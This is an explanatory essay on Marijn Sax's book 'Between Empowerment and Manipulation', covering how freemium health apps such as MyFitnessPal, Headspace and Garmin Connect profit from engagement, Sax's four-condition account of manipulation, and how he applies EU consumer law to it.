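# Marijn Sax's "Between Empowerment and Manipulation": the ethics and regulation of for-profit health apps

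## What is the book about, and how do for-profit health apps make their money?

*Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021) is a study of for-profit health apps by Marijn Sax, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. These are apps that people download from Apple's or Google's store and that companies market as good for their health and run to make money. Examples include the calorie counter MyFitnessPal, Strava for runners and cyclists, the meditation app Headspace, and the apps that go with Fitbit's and Garmin's activity trackers. Such apps can help people because they record how users eat, sleep and move, their providers can learn from those records where users tend to fail, and users who trust the apps may follow their advice. Sax argues that these same things put providers in a good position to manipulate users for profit, though he says popular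 health apps are not always or necessarily manipulative.

Sax defended the work as a doctoral dissertation at the Faculty of Law on 26 March 2021, and Wolters Kluwer published it as a book later that year. His supervisors were Natali Helberger (law), Beate Roessler (philosophy) and Nadine Bol (communication science). Sax mainly builds on an earlier account of manipulation that Roessler published with Daniel Susser and Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum sat on his examining committee.

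Sax aims to develop an ethical test that separates legitimate from illegitimate attempts to influence people through a digital choice architecture, his term for a digital environment whose design steers what people choose in it. He then uses the test to propose a reading of existing EU consumer law, chiefly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. He develops his concepts from the ethical tensions he finds in how real apps work, though he admits that nobody could spot such a tension without some prior idea of what is at stake. He comes to the law as an outsider. He argues that legal rules need interpretation, that no single interpretation is necessarily the correct one, and that a moral philosopher may propose one as long as lawyers could find it plausible.

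Although for-profit health apps collect a lot of data, the book is not a study of data protection law. Sax thinks privacy matters but is secondary to his problem. Providers need data to learn what influences a given user, so privacy can protect users by withholding it. This addresses a precondition of manipulation but doesn't explain what is wrong with manipulation itself. Sax also thinks privacy already gets enough attention because of a "privacy reflex", his term for people's tendency to ask about privacy first whenever a service collects data, and often to go no further. Several of the design techniques in the book's first chapter need hardly any personal data, which gives his view some further support.

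### From a free download to revenue

Researchers and journalists tend to ask whether health apps work and whether they handle data properly. Sax observes that in both cases they treat the app as a tool with one purpose, the user's health. He starts from the fact that the popular apps are businesses, which he shows with their job advertisements. In July 2018 MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter, was looking for an account executive to sell advertising to makers of packaged goods and to "quick service restaurants", meaning fast-food chains. Headspace wanted an analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and engagement".

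An app can earn money in four main ways: a one-off price, advertising, in-app purchases, and subscriptions. Nearly all the widely used health apps are freemium, meaning that they are free to install and earn money later through one or more of the last three. A provider that charges a one-off price is paid when the user installs the app, whereas a freemium provider's income depends on what the user does over the following months. Users who never pay can still be profitable because they look at advertisements and leave data behind, but they have to keep using the app. The business therefore depends on engagement, or how much people use the app, and conversion, or how many of them do the thing that earns money.

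Apple and Google tell developers this openly. Sax quotes Apple's guidance that "the path to monetization is through engagement" and its advice that freemium developers "prepare for the long term" and build analytics into the app. Google suggested that developers study average revenue per paying user and experiment with prices, and it described conversion as "your main success metric". Apple's guidance was not new when Sax read it. The Next Web (2016) listed a section called "Using the Freemium Model" in an update to Apple's developer site that April. Because both companies were addressing developers of every kind of app, their guidance shows what a freemium developer has reason to do, but seeing what the makers of health apps did still requires looking at particular apps.

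Part of the answer lies in behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart predictably from careful reasoning. Daniel Kahneman, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea that much of what we do comes from fast, automatic thinking that relies on mental shortcuts. These shortcuts mostly serve us well, but they fail in predictable ways, and people who design the setting of a choice can use those failures to influence it. Thaler and Sunstein proposed doing this for people's own good and called it nudging. App developers adopted the technique and could use it for whatever purpose they chose.

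Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for developers, turns it into a four-step loop called the Hook Model. First, a trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user to act. The user then does something, usually something easy like opening the app. A reward follows, and it has to vary because people lose interest in rewards they can predict. Finally, the user puts in time, effort and eventually money. Eyal calls this last step "storing value", and it makes a return more likely, partly because the developer can use what the user has stored to create the next trigger. In a running app, for example, a runner might hear that a friend has finished a run, open the app to look, find an unpredictable amount of praise for her own last run, and record another. Her friends respond to the new run, and their responses become her next notification. The loop does not require a profile of her in particular.

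Sax finds simpler techniques in the apps themselves. People tend to accept whatever option a designer has set in advance, and Headspace put a ten-day programme at the top of the screen for new users, rather than a single session that would have brought them in for only one day. People also avoid effort, which designers call "friction". Entering a home-cooked meal into a calorie counter is tedious, so MyFitnessPal offered recipes with a "Log It" button that filled in the figures at once. The button was convenient, but it also led users to the company's blog, where many of the recipes and articles contained native advertising, meaning advertisements made to look like the content around them. This illustrates Sax's subject, since the same feature served both users and advertisers, but users could see only how it served them.

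Personal data add to this in two ways. First, developers can test ideas from behavioural economics on their users. In an A/B test, a developer shows two versions of a screen to two groups of users and compares the results. If 3% of users subscribe after seeing one wording and 4% after seeing the other, the developer can keep the second without knowing why it worked better. Second, with enough data, a provider can learn which approach works on which sort of person and at what time of day, and tailor the app to each user.

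How far this might go is somewhat speculative. Sax cites press reports of a leaked Facebook document from 2017 about algorithms to pinpoint moments when young people "need a confidence boost", with particular interest in those thinking about "working out and losing weight". He also borrows the term "hypernudging" from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who uses it for steering that a system continuously updates and tailors to each person in real time. Placing the salad in front of the lasagne is an ordinary nudge, the same for everybody, whereas a hypernudge would rearrange the counter for each customer. Google was already selling developers the components, including a tool for changing an app's look and feel for a chosen audience. But Facebook is not a health app, and Sax doubts whether hypernudging in Yeung's full sense was happening inside apps at all, though he thinks he can show an early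 form of it.

### Garmin Connect's "Insights"

Sax uses his own Garmin vívosmart HR as an example. He bought the bracelet at the start of his research, and it continuously recorded his heart rate, his steps, the stairs he climbed and the calories he burned. The companion app, Garmin Connect, showed him messages through a feature called "Insights". One predicted from his activity so far that he would take only 5,600 steps that day and suggested a walk in the coming hours. Another said that he was on course for his goal. A third said that 67 per cent of people of his age and sex had slept more than he had in the past month, and that sleep was good for the heart and the brain.

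To produce the first message, software worked out the wearer's usual pattern, compared the day's count with it and forecast a total. If the forecast fell short of the goal, the app sent a warning while there was still time to walk. The app also adjusted the goal based on past and predicted movement, using a rule that Garmin did not disclose. The sleep message compared the wearer with other people. It didn't indicate how much sleep the wearer needed, but few people like to hear that two thirds of their peers are doing better. Sax calls the feature "proto-hypernudging" because another wearer would have received different messages at different times.

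Some of the advice was followed by "Read More" items that seemed to be advertising but were in the same style as the advice. Two of them led to wellness tips from the Cleveland Clinic Wellness Institute, on pages with a banner for a gift shop. These items weren't marked as sponsored. Sax presumes they were, because Garmin's website listed the institute as a partner and a company is unlikely to give others access to its systems for free, but he says the exact relationship was unclear.

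The Garmin example is a convincing demonstration of personal steering, but it would be a weak case of exploitation, since a reminder to take a walk serves the person who gets it and the commercial part rests on an inference about a partnership. Sax presents it only as a beginning. He says Garmin could next vary the tone and layout for each user, record which version gets the most clicks, match advertisements to finer profiles, and find out when a given person is most susceptible to them. He predicts that the messages will become better at producing behaviour that profits the company.

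In March 2025 Garmin introduced Connect+, a paid plan with AI-generated "Active Intelligence" insights for $6.99 a month. According to DC Rainmaker (2025), a site that reviews sports technology, this was the first time Garmin had charged for the kind of features it would previously have included for free. Gizmodo (2025) reported that the free tier remained and that the paid suggestions drew on each user's health and activity history. Sax was therefore right that Garmin would look for revenue in its continuing relationship with users and in their personal data. Connect+ doesn't support his more worrying forecast, of advertisements timed to a user's weak moments, because customers can see the monthly fee and refuse to pay it.

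### Stretching health into wellness

Sax's description of the business covers both design and what providers say health is. He discusses health in his second chapter, beginning with a philosophical dispute over how to define it. For Christopher Boorse, each part of the body has a natural function, which is its standard contribution to the goals of the organism. Disease is the failure of a part to perform its function, and health is the absence of disease. Whether somebody is healthy is then a biological question, which can be answered without judging that health is good. Lennart Nordenfelt instead defines health in terms of the whole person, who is healthy if, in standard circumstances, they are able to reach their vital goals. These are the goals whose fulfilment is necessary and jointly sufficient for their minimal happiness.

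The two theories can disagree about whether an injury makes someone less healthy. Suppose two young adults have identical bodies, except that one has a knee injury that hurts only when she runs. On Boorse's view she is less healthy, because part of a knee's function is to let a person run. On Nordenfelt's view it depends on what she wants. If she has always hated running, the injury may not prevent her from doing anything that matters to her happiness, and the two can be equally healthy. Nordenfelt also takes social conditions into account, so a friend who pushes a wheelchair can restore an ability that a broken leg has taken away.

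Sax thinks that no fact settles which concept of health is correct, and that people adopt one or another for a purpose. A surgeon examining a knee has good reason to use Boorse's concept. App providers face no such constraint, so they can choose the meaning that sells. He argues that they offer "wellness", which covers anything that makes a person do well or feel good, and that nobody can finally meet the demand that comes with it. Here he follows the philosopher Ignaas Devisch, who holds that people once counted as healthy until they fell ill, but now count as unhealthy until they prove otherwise, and must keep proving it.

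Fitbit's website in 2020 fits the description closely. The company wrote that fitness is "not just about gym time. It's all the time", and that "every bit makes a big impact". Its customer stories featured a man who returned to the gym after a motorcycle accident had partly paralysed him, a woman who lost weight and gained a more positive outlook, and a musician who used guided breathing against stage fright. The site offered something for every kind of life, and all of it required a device that people wear day and night.

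MyFitnessPal is the more revealing case, because it was described in the app store as a calorie counter. When Sax opened it, calories took up two lines at the top of the home screen. Blog posts filled around 90 per cent of the screen and kept loading as he scrolled. They covered yoga, skincare, alarm clocks, workout playlists and family holidays. Posts about yoga linked to the web shop of Under Armour, the sportswear company that then owned the app, and an article on choosing workout headphones was entirely an advertisement for Under Armour's own headphones. One salad recipe linked to a food blogger's version of the same dish, which linked to sponsored posts and an Amazon product page for chia seeds.

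This breadth helps every source of revenue. More people have a reason to install the app, more advertisers have products that fit it, and a workout app can offer yoga as a paid extra. Subscriptions benefit most from the idea that health is never finished, because it implies that users will always need the app.

It is harder to show that commerce explains the wide meaning. The World Health Organization has defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being since 1948, long before health apps existed, and a company that sincerely believed in that definition might write much the same slogans as Fitbit. Sax also cannot object that wellness is a false idea of health, because he has said that no concept of health is the true one. On Nordenfelt's theory, help with stage fright could well contribute to a musician's health. Sax's complaint has to be that providers call something healthy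 because they can sell it. The headphones support that complaint, but the breathing exercises do not clearly do so.

### The evidence and its date

Sax relies on job advertisements, guides for developers, company websites and his own use of the apps, with much of this material preserved in screenshots and none of it later than 2020. These sources are useful for studying incentives, since a company that advertises for someone to raise retention presumably wants retention raised. But they don't show an outsider which experiments a provider ran, whether it ever singled out users at a weak moment, or how many people changed their behaviour as a result. Sax also chose well-known apps and took from them the features that illustrate his argument, so the chapters don't show how common those features are. The size of the audience is uncertain too. He puts MyFitnessPal at over 150 million users, but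 notes that Google's store gave only a floor of 50 million downloads and that he could not easily verify the higher figures.

Some of the companies have been sold. Under Armour sold MyFitnessPal to the investment firm Francisco Partners at the end of 2020, and Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021. Garmin also acquired TrainingPeaks and TrainHeroic, two platforms that connect athletes with coaches, in July 2026 (*Garmin Buys TrainingPeaks and TrainHeroic*, Mergers & Acquisitions, 2026). The advice to developers has changed much less. Apple's *Choosing a business model* still recommends deciding how an app will make money before building it, and Apple's *Freemium Games* explains how to "acquire, engage, and retain players".

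## When does a health app manipulate its users?

A provider does not necessarily wrong its users by steering them. Doctors, coaches and friends also influence what people do about their health, and people often want them to. Sax chooses autonomy as the standard for his ethical test because he thinks nearly everyone in a liberal democracy accepts it as a value.

Sax begins with a deliberately minimal account of autonomy, taken largely from the philosopher John Christman. An autonomous person is competent, meaning she can weigh her options and decide for herself which of her motives to act on. Her values and desires are also authentic, meaning they are her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own. Some say it is hers if she endorses it on reflection, whereas Christman says it is hers if she would not resist the process that gave it to her, given the chance.

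Sax adds that nobody becomes autonomous alone. Parents, teachers and friends help people learn to make decisions, and bad relationships can damage that ability. The philosopher Marina Oshana makes decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy, so that people who live without them lack it. Sax rejects this definition because someone who grew up in an abusive home can still learn to run her own life, though it will be harder. He thinks relationships help cause autonomy but aren't part of its definition. Because people use health apps for months or years, he asks how the whole relationship with an app affects a user's ability to decide, as well as whether she chose freely on a given day.

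An app can support autonomy even when it restricts what someone does. Suppose a woman wants to lose weight but keeps giving in to snacks. She installs an app that tracks her meals and notifies her when she usually feels the urge. Sax counts this as support because the woman chose the restriction to act on the desire she cares about more. A suggestion she never asked for can also support her autonomy. If an app proposes a cuisine she has never tried and on reflection she takes to it, the new desire is hers even though the app prompted it. She needs to know enough about the influence to accept or refuse it. The provider may use techniques that it doesn't explain, as long as it tells her beforehand that it will.

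### Why the same knowledge can help or exploit

The provider can time the reminder well only if it knows when she is weak. Sax uses "vulnerability" for any characteristic of a person that somebody can exploit, which is much broader than the legal idea of a vulnerable consumer. Some concern health, such as a weak knee or a tendency to depression. Others are biases, such as a strong sensitivity to what friends are doing. A running app can use a history of injuries to plan safer training, or motivate a sociable runner by showing her what her friends have done.

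Sax also borrows a distinction between occurrent vulnerabilities, which have already appeared, and dispositional ones, which would appear only under certain conditions. He imagines a healthy, successful young person who has short, intense moments of insecurity about their body at very predictable times. Most people who know this person might never notice. A provider that records behaviour around the clock could learn when these moments occur, and one that experiments with its app might learn how to trigger them.

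Users also have to trust the provider to keep their information safe and use it properly. Trust involves risk, because a person with a guarantee would not need it. It is also a state of mind, so a designer can produce it without deserving it. Sax gives the example of a counselling chatbot. People may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell another person, so a chatbot they trust could help some who would otherwise have kept quiet. But if the company behind it used what they confide for marketing without clearly telling them, their conversations and their trust could be the same. Sax thinks the seriousness of such a betrayal depends mostly on what people have entrusted. It matters little if someone eats the sandwich you asked them to hold, but betraying trust about health is serious because health is important to almost everyone.

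### The four conditions

Sax defines manipulation as an infiltration of someone's decision-making that meets four conditions. An influence that meets only three is not manipulation, even to a lesser degree. He places manipulation between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. His definition also makes manipulation wrong unless something else outweighs the wrong. A parent who uses indirect means to get her daughter to stay in and do her homework is therefore not manipulating her in Sax's sense, because the parent acts out of concern for the girl.

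The first condition is that manipulation is intentional, although people can feel manipulated when nobody meant to manipulate them. Sax applies this condition to apps by pointing out that providers deliberately design and adjust them, as the providers' job advertisements suggest.

Second, the manipulator uses the target for its own ends, and either disregards the target's true interests or merely "encapsulates" them, which means taking them into account only because doing so serves those ends. The manipulator need not want to hurt anybody. A company that offers calm only to sell subscriptions can meet this condition even though its customers may well become calmer.

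The third condition is that the manipulator targets characteristics it can exploit, whether it knows about them, infers them or just presumes them. Headspace, for instance, could build a good profile of a user's anxieties from the meditations she chooses. Using that profile to sell her more sessions would not always be best for her mental health. Presuming requires even less information, since a provider can safely assume that people want to be healthy. Sax suspects that providers can also create the weaknesses they exploit, by teaching users to worry about health in every part of their lives.

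Finally, the manipulator never announces what it is doing, though the manipulation may still work if the target finds out. Sax points to Headspace's soft colours and smiling cartoon figures, which do not suggest data analysis, and to advertisements that MyFitnessPal presented as health articles.

The first two conditions exclude very little. In *Optimization of What?*, a journal article that condenses the argument, Sax (2021) concedes that they are typical of any business dealing with consumers, so the other two have to separate manipulation from ordinary selling. He admits that the definition could be stretched to cover even a billboard. A company puts it up on purpose and for its own gain, and plays on the desires or fears of people passing by without telling them so. He replies that a billboard deserves less scrutiny because it shows everybody the same message in one place, while a health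 app can learn about its users over time and reach them at any moment. This is sensible, but it means that personalisation and constant access explain much of what is worrying about apps, and the four conditions require neither.

### Engagement is not health

The second condition seems hard to apply to a health app, because using the app is supposed to be good for people. Sax answers that a provider aiming at health would encourage each user to use the app only as much as is good for her. Some users would then use it less than they do now, and a few would not use it at all. A provider that tries to raise everyone's engagement is therefore pursuing a goal other than health. Users may still become healthier, but Sax calls this a "contingent by-product". He leaves open whether health apps generally improve health.

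His main example is calorie counting. In *It's Definitely Been a Journey*, Eikey and Reddy (2017) interviewed 16 women with a history of eating disorders who were using or had used weight-loss apps. They found that the apps could contribute to disordered eating and worsen it, but that the women's use and opinions of them changed over time. To show that the problem extends beyond people with eating disorders, Sax cites the sociologist Deborah Lupton's qualitative research with Australian women. Lupton reported that food-tracking apps could lead to "frustration, disappointment, the fear of becoming too controlled", as well as annoyance or guilt.

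Interviews can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are or what caused them. In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, another interview study, 20 of the 24 participants thought that their eating disorder had begun before they used the apps. Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, reviewed 27 quantitative studies with 10,584 participants in total. Most were one-off surveys, and these fairly consistently found more disordered eating among people who used trackers. The experiments did not reproduce the link. They included three randomised trials, which compared using a tracker with not using one:

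- 262 female students, with a Fitbit for ten days;
- 192 female students, with MyFitnessPal for a month;
- 250 people seeking to lose weight, with MyFitnessPal for 15 weeks over the course of a year.

Moody and colleagues conclude that it is not yet known whether trackers increase disordered eating or whether people with disordered eating are more likely to use trackers. The three trials can't show which is true for people who already have an eating disorder, because none of them recruited from that group.

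This weakens any claim that calorie counters commonly cause eating disorders, but Sax needs to show only that more use is not always better for the user, and the interviews are enough to support that. His next step is more open to doubt, because a company might use engagement as a rough measure of whether people find its app helpful, which is different from disregarding their interests. Sax therefore limits his charge to companies that pursue engagement indiscriminately. One way to check whether a company does so is to see if it ever uses its data to leave certain users alone, as Sax thinks it should. Some trackers warn users who enter very few calories, but Moody and colleagues report evidence that people commonly get around such safeguards or even find them motivating.

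Sax claims that competition does not guarantee that providers will look after users' health. A defender of free markets could object that it does, because users will abandon an app that doesn't serve them. Sax has two replies. Competition rewards a provider for convincing users that it serves them, even if it doesn't. Users also often cannot see how an app is influencing them, so they may be unable to judge whether it serves them. The first reply is more convincing for wellness than for running, where people can check their times. Neither reply shows that competition usually fails, but Sax does not claim that it does.

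### Jenn and Strava

Sax invents a user called Jenn, who installs the free version of Strava and then pays for the premium features. She can explain that tracking motivates her, that she has compared Strava's features, and that she trusts the company with her data. Sax then supposes that Strava had correctly identified her as a compulsive tracker and aimed personalised offers at that compulsion. Jenn is still competent, because she can reason clearly. But she does not identify with the compulsion that helped to produce her decision, so the decision may not be authentic. Sax offers no evidence that Strava has done this.

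Sax uses Jenn to explain autonomy and does not apply the four conditions to her case, which would take a few more assumptions. Suppose Strava's staff deliberately build a system to find compulsive trackers and sell to them, which satisfies the first condition. They want the subscription fee and ignore the likelihood that more tracking will make Jenn worse, which satisfies the second. The system infers her compulsion from how often she opens the app and times the offer accordingly, which satisfies the third. The offer looks like any other discount, with no explanation of why she received it, which satisfies the fourth.

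Small changes to the example would change the verdict. If Strava used the same inference to suggest a rest day out of concern for her, it would be serving her interests, so the second condition would not be met. The third would not be met if Strava sent every user the same discount without compulsive trackers in mind. The fourth would not be met if Strava told her she was getting the offer because she seemed unable to stop tracking, though she might then be less likely to accept it.

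*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes a similar user, Elisa, who is also imaginary. She uses MyFitnessPal and has exercise bulimia, which compels her to exercise excessively to burn calories. The paper cites a survey of people with eating disorders, many of whom used the app and thought it contributed to their symptoms. Elisa's case differs because MyFitnessPal could make her worse without anyone detecting her condition or designing anything around it. By Sax's definition, the app would then have harmed her without manipulating her.

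### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Sax builds on the account of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation is hidden by definition. In their view, once I know that someone is trying to steer me, I take that into account like any other fact, and the decision is mine again. Sax imagines a user who knows exactly how Headspace plays on her insecurities because she once worked in its data science department. The app might still get her to subscribe at a bad moment, and Sax would call this manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would agree that it could happen but would not call it manipulation. Both sides are defining a technical term, so they disagree mainly about which wrong the term should refer to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are concerned with people losing authorship of their decisions, while Sax is concerned with companies building systems that search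 for people's weak points, which he thinks is wrong even if the people know about it.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives another reason to agree with Sax that manipulation need not be hidden. If it had to be, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop manipulating as soon as the customer saw through him, even by luck. Whether the salesman was manipulating would then depend on the customer, even though the salesman had done nothing differently. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be regulating the people who use them.

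Sax's fourth condition avoids this problem because it concerns what the manipulator does. But he words it in two ways. In some places it requires only that the manipulator not announce the attempt, which is true of almost every seller. In others it requires that the manipulator try to conceal it, as with advertisements that look like articles. Only the stricter version does much to separate manipulation from ordinary commerce, and even the looser one may exclude too much. Klenk discusses a man who wants a promotion and tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink, while making no secret of his intentions. Most people would probably call that manipulation, yet on Sax's definition the man could escape the charge by announcing his plan. A company that disclosed its methods frankly enough could try the same defence.

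### From single acts to whole environments

A person has been manipulated only if the attempt succeeded. Nobody could check this for hundreds of millions of interactions in an app, so Sax, again following Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, looks at the environment as a whole. An app, or part of one, is manipulative if the provider designs and runs it in a way that the provider can be reasonably sure will manipulate at least some users. It can therefore be manipulative even if other users are unaffected.

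"At least some users" is a very low bar for an app with 50 million users, because a reminder that exploited only one in a million would still exploit about 50 people. A provider could hardly rule this out for any effective reminder, even a well-meant one. However, Sax applies the phrase only where "the manipulative intent is really there". On this reading, critics do not have to find individual victims, and not every risky feature counts as manipulation. The phrase still does not distinguish an environment that manipulates 50 people from one that manipulates five million. Sax reduces the problem somewhat by judging particular features, and he says most apps are not manipulative in their entirety.

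Sax's account therefore depends heavily on intent. He accepts that a company pursuing profit may end up targeting a particular vulnerability without aiming to. He still counts this as intentional, because the company designed the system deliberately and could foresee that it would target some vulnerability. But foreseeing a result is different from intending it. A dentist can foresee that a treatment will hurt without intending the pain. Suppose that the winning wording in an A/B test works by frightening anxious users, and the company doesn't know it. The company intended to sell subscriptions, but it is not obvious that it intended to exploit anyone's anxiety.

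Klenk's own theory handles this case more easily. He holds that people manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals reasons for it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this view to software that tests designs and automatically installs the winner. Someone who runs it without meaning to trick anybody can still act manipulatively by being indifferent to how the winning design works. Klenk's theory counts far more as manipulation than Sax's does. Parents often manipulate small children in Klenk's sense, and so would a charity whose exercise app kept people going with whatever worked. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

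Sax could adopt part of this view without giving up his own. His second condition already mentions indifference to the target's interests, which would exclude the charity. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) tries something similar, combining Klenk's carelessness with the view that manipulation is hidden. A company that deliberately searches for whatever sells, without caring whether it works by exploiting weakness, can fairly be called willing to exploit weaknesses, even if it has no particular one in mind. This is probably the best reading of Sax's position, although it requires less than "intentional" usually means. An investigator would then have to find out whether anyone at the company had asked why the winning version did better, but wouldn't need a memo about anxious users.

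## How does the book propose to use EU consumer law against manipulation?

Sax wants to use the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which bans unfair practices by businesses towards consumers. Each member state writes the rules into its own law, and its courts and consumer authorities apply them. Under Article 11, they can stop an unfair practice without proof that the trader intended it or that anybody lost money. Whether a company meant to exploit anyone therefore matters much less under the directive than in Sax's ethics, where it matters a good deal.

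Sax picks the UCPD because legal scholars describe its aim as protecting the consumer's autonomy, which is also the value behind his ethical test. One of these scholars, Hans Micklitz, writes that autonomy in this area of law "needs a reference point outside the legal system", and Sax offers his own account of autonomy as that reference point. He doesn't claim that the UCPD is a complete answer, or the best one. He also says that national judges ultimately decide what it means and that he has not surveyed their judgments. He relies instead on commentaries. Several of the ones he uses most date from 2006, more than a year before member states had to start applying the rules, so they are a good guide to what the wording allows but can't show how courts later applied it.

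The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has three layers. A blacklist in Annex I names 31 practices that are always unfair. Articles 6 to 9 ban misleading and aggressive practices more broadly. Article 5, the general clause, bans any other practice that falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Following Micklitz, Sax would begin with the blacklist and turn to the general clause only when nothing more specific fits.

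### Does it cover a free app?

A practice falls under the UCPD if it is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product (Article 2(d)). To count as misleading or aggressive, it must also be likely to change a "transactional decision", which Article 2(k) defines to include decisions about whether to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product. Commentators read both terms broadly. Chris Willett considers it enough that a dealing has "some commercial flavour".

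Sax argues that users of a free app make a transactional decision when they start using it, keep using it or hand over data, even if they never pay, because a freemium provider makes its money from continued use. The legal definition of a transactional decision supports this reading, since it includes decisions to keep a product.

Sax also wants the law to cover the design of the whole app. A company could object that a notification about a friend liking a blog post sells nothing. Sax responds by citing Apple's advice to developers that revenue comes through engagement, and he therefore counts the notification as part of the selling. He admits that the UCPD doesn't fit this approach easily, because it treats the market as a series of separate dealings, whereas an app's design choices work together over months. His argument is convincing for a particular feature built to bring people back.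 But he also says that nearly everything users do in such apps is transactional. If so, requiring a link to a transaction excludes almost nothing, and the other tests have to separate fair design from unfair design.

### Who is the average user of a health app?

Judges normally assess a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect (Recital 18). Traders therefore don't have to foresee every unusual reaction. In Sax's example, a shop selling rubber ducks need not anticipate the one customer who is terrified of them. Article 5(3) makes an exception for practices likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group" whose members are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen this effect. A judge then considers the average member of that group. On the usual reading,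 only children, the elderly and disabled people count as vulnerable.

Sax thinks this division doesn't work for health apps, because ordinary consumers have biases too and may be vulnerable for only an hour. He imagines a well-off professional who comes home exhausted on a Friday evening, painfully aware of being single, and a trader who chooses that moment to sell him something related to his loneliness. Concern about health gives providers many such opportunities, so a fit, successful young woman who logs her meals every day may be as exposed as anybody. As legal support, Sax notes that Recital 19 introduces its list of vulnerable characteristics with "such as", and that a 2016 study for the European Commission described vulnerability as a spectrum along which people move. He concludes that anyone who regularly uses such an app may be vulnerable, though not that every consumer always is.

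*Health as a Means Towards Profitable Ends* (Sax, Helberger and Bol, 2018) had already suggested that health app users might be vulnerable in this way. It divided autonomy into independence, authenticity and having enough options, and examined how an app could threaten each when someone installs it, starts using it and keeps using it. It also reported a survey of a representative sample of 1,029 Dutch mobile users, some of whom used health apps. Respondents rated statements about the apps' motives and personalised advertising on scales from 1 to 7.

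| | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that developers' main interest is improving users' health | 38.1% | 26.7% |
| Preferred personalised advertisements to generic ones | 38.1% | 26.5% |
| Thought personalised advertisements more persuasive | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| Thought personalised advertisements better able to influence their own behaviour | 43.9% | 35.5% |
| Average scepticism about mixing health and commercial content | 4.10 | 4.81 |
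| Average belief that the apps intend to manipulate | 3.61 | 4.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant, so users were less suspicious than non-users, although they were more likely to think that personalised advertising worked on them. Sax and colleagues suggest that users may have learned from experience that there is little to worry about, or that unsuspicious people may be more likely to install the apps in the first place. The survey does not show which explanation is right. It also measured people's beliefs about being influenced, not whether anything influenced them, so it is a reason to investigate whether users are vulnerable but does not establish that they are.

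A further difficulty with widening the legal category is that if anyone may be vulnerable at some time, the vulnerable are no longer a clearly identifiable group, and a standard written for exceptions becomes the rule. As an ethicist, Sax is drawn to broadening the legal concept of vulnerability, but he says one could also leave it mostly alone and make the average consumer more human. The second option fits the text much better, and it need not make the standard meaningless. The duck seller deserves protection because he could not have known about the phobia, but he would not deserve it if his software had found the frightened customer and used her fear to sell to her. Article 5(2)(b) also provides that a practice directed at a particular group is judged against the average member of that group. A court might treat the users whom an app has singled out as insecure as such a group, though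 it is uncertain whether people selected by software for one evening would qualify.

### What disclosure can do

Max-EuP 2012's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, draws the usual distinction between the rules on misleading practices, which protect the basis of a consumer's choice, and the rules on aggressive practices, which protect her freedom to choose. Article 6 bans false information and true information presented deceptively. Article 7 bans leaving out what the average consumer needs to know, including a practice's commercial intent when this isn't clear from the context.

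The obvious target is advertising disguised as health advice. Sax describes a post in MyFitnessPal's main feed, "A Day in the Life of a Yoga Teacher", that included unlabelled advertisements for skin care products, which he considers clearly misleading. Most such advertising has some kind of label, and the usual question is whether an average consumer would recognise it as advertising. Sax would be stricter and treat most of it in health apps as misleading even when it is labelled. Many users have relied on the app for months by the time they see it, so they are less likely to question what looks like more of the app's advice.

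Sax and colleagues discuss a similar case in MealMatch, a recipe app promoted by a Dutch health insurer, in which dieticians commented on the recipes. Below the cooking instructions, in the same font and layout, a text described John's mission to get everybody eating fish once a week and linked to a shop selling fish. They think this practice was probably unfair because it hid John's reason for giving the advice, even though the advice may well have been sound. They also suggest extending item 11 of the blacklist, which bans unmarked advertorials in the media, to advertising that looks like health advice.

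Sax objects more broadly to apps that invite people to "start for free" without explaining that they earn money from users' attention and data. He cites the Italian consumer authority, which fined Facebook in 2018 for similar conduct, and suggests that item 20 of the blacklist, on products falsely described as free, might also apply. This argument is weaker, because Article 7 does not require a company to announce a commercial intent that is already apparent, and in the Dutch survey only 29% of respondents agreed that developers were mainly interested in users' health. Sax replies that people worried about their health may be less alert than usual. Users may also know that an app makes money without knowing for whom. *Smartphone Users' Persuasion Knowledge in the Context of Consumer mHealth Apps* cites the Baby Center app, whose affiliation with Johnson & Johnson was once indicated only by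 subtle cues such as pop-up advertisements.

Sax would like to call a manipulative environment misleading in itself, because its provider designs it to influence people without their noticing. But he concedes that Articles 6 and 7 deal almost entirely with information, so even a successful case about misleading practices would probably produce only a better label or a longer explanation. He cites research in which people were bad at recognising native advertising and labels helped only moderately. He also thinks manipulation can work even on someone who knows about it.

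### Why Sax prefers undue influence

Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The blacklist's examples of aggressive practices are obvious ones, such as a salesman ignoring a request to leave the consumer's home. Undue influence can be subtler. Article 2(j) defines it as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

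Sax argues that health app providers can hold such a position because of the data they hold and their users' trust. Someone who trusts an app tells it more and examines its suggestions less, and she may come to feel she needs it to stay healthy. In his view, a provider exploits this power when it meets his four conditions for manipulating her. Article 9 partly supports this view, because it requires courts to consider the timing of a practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

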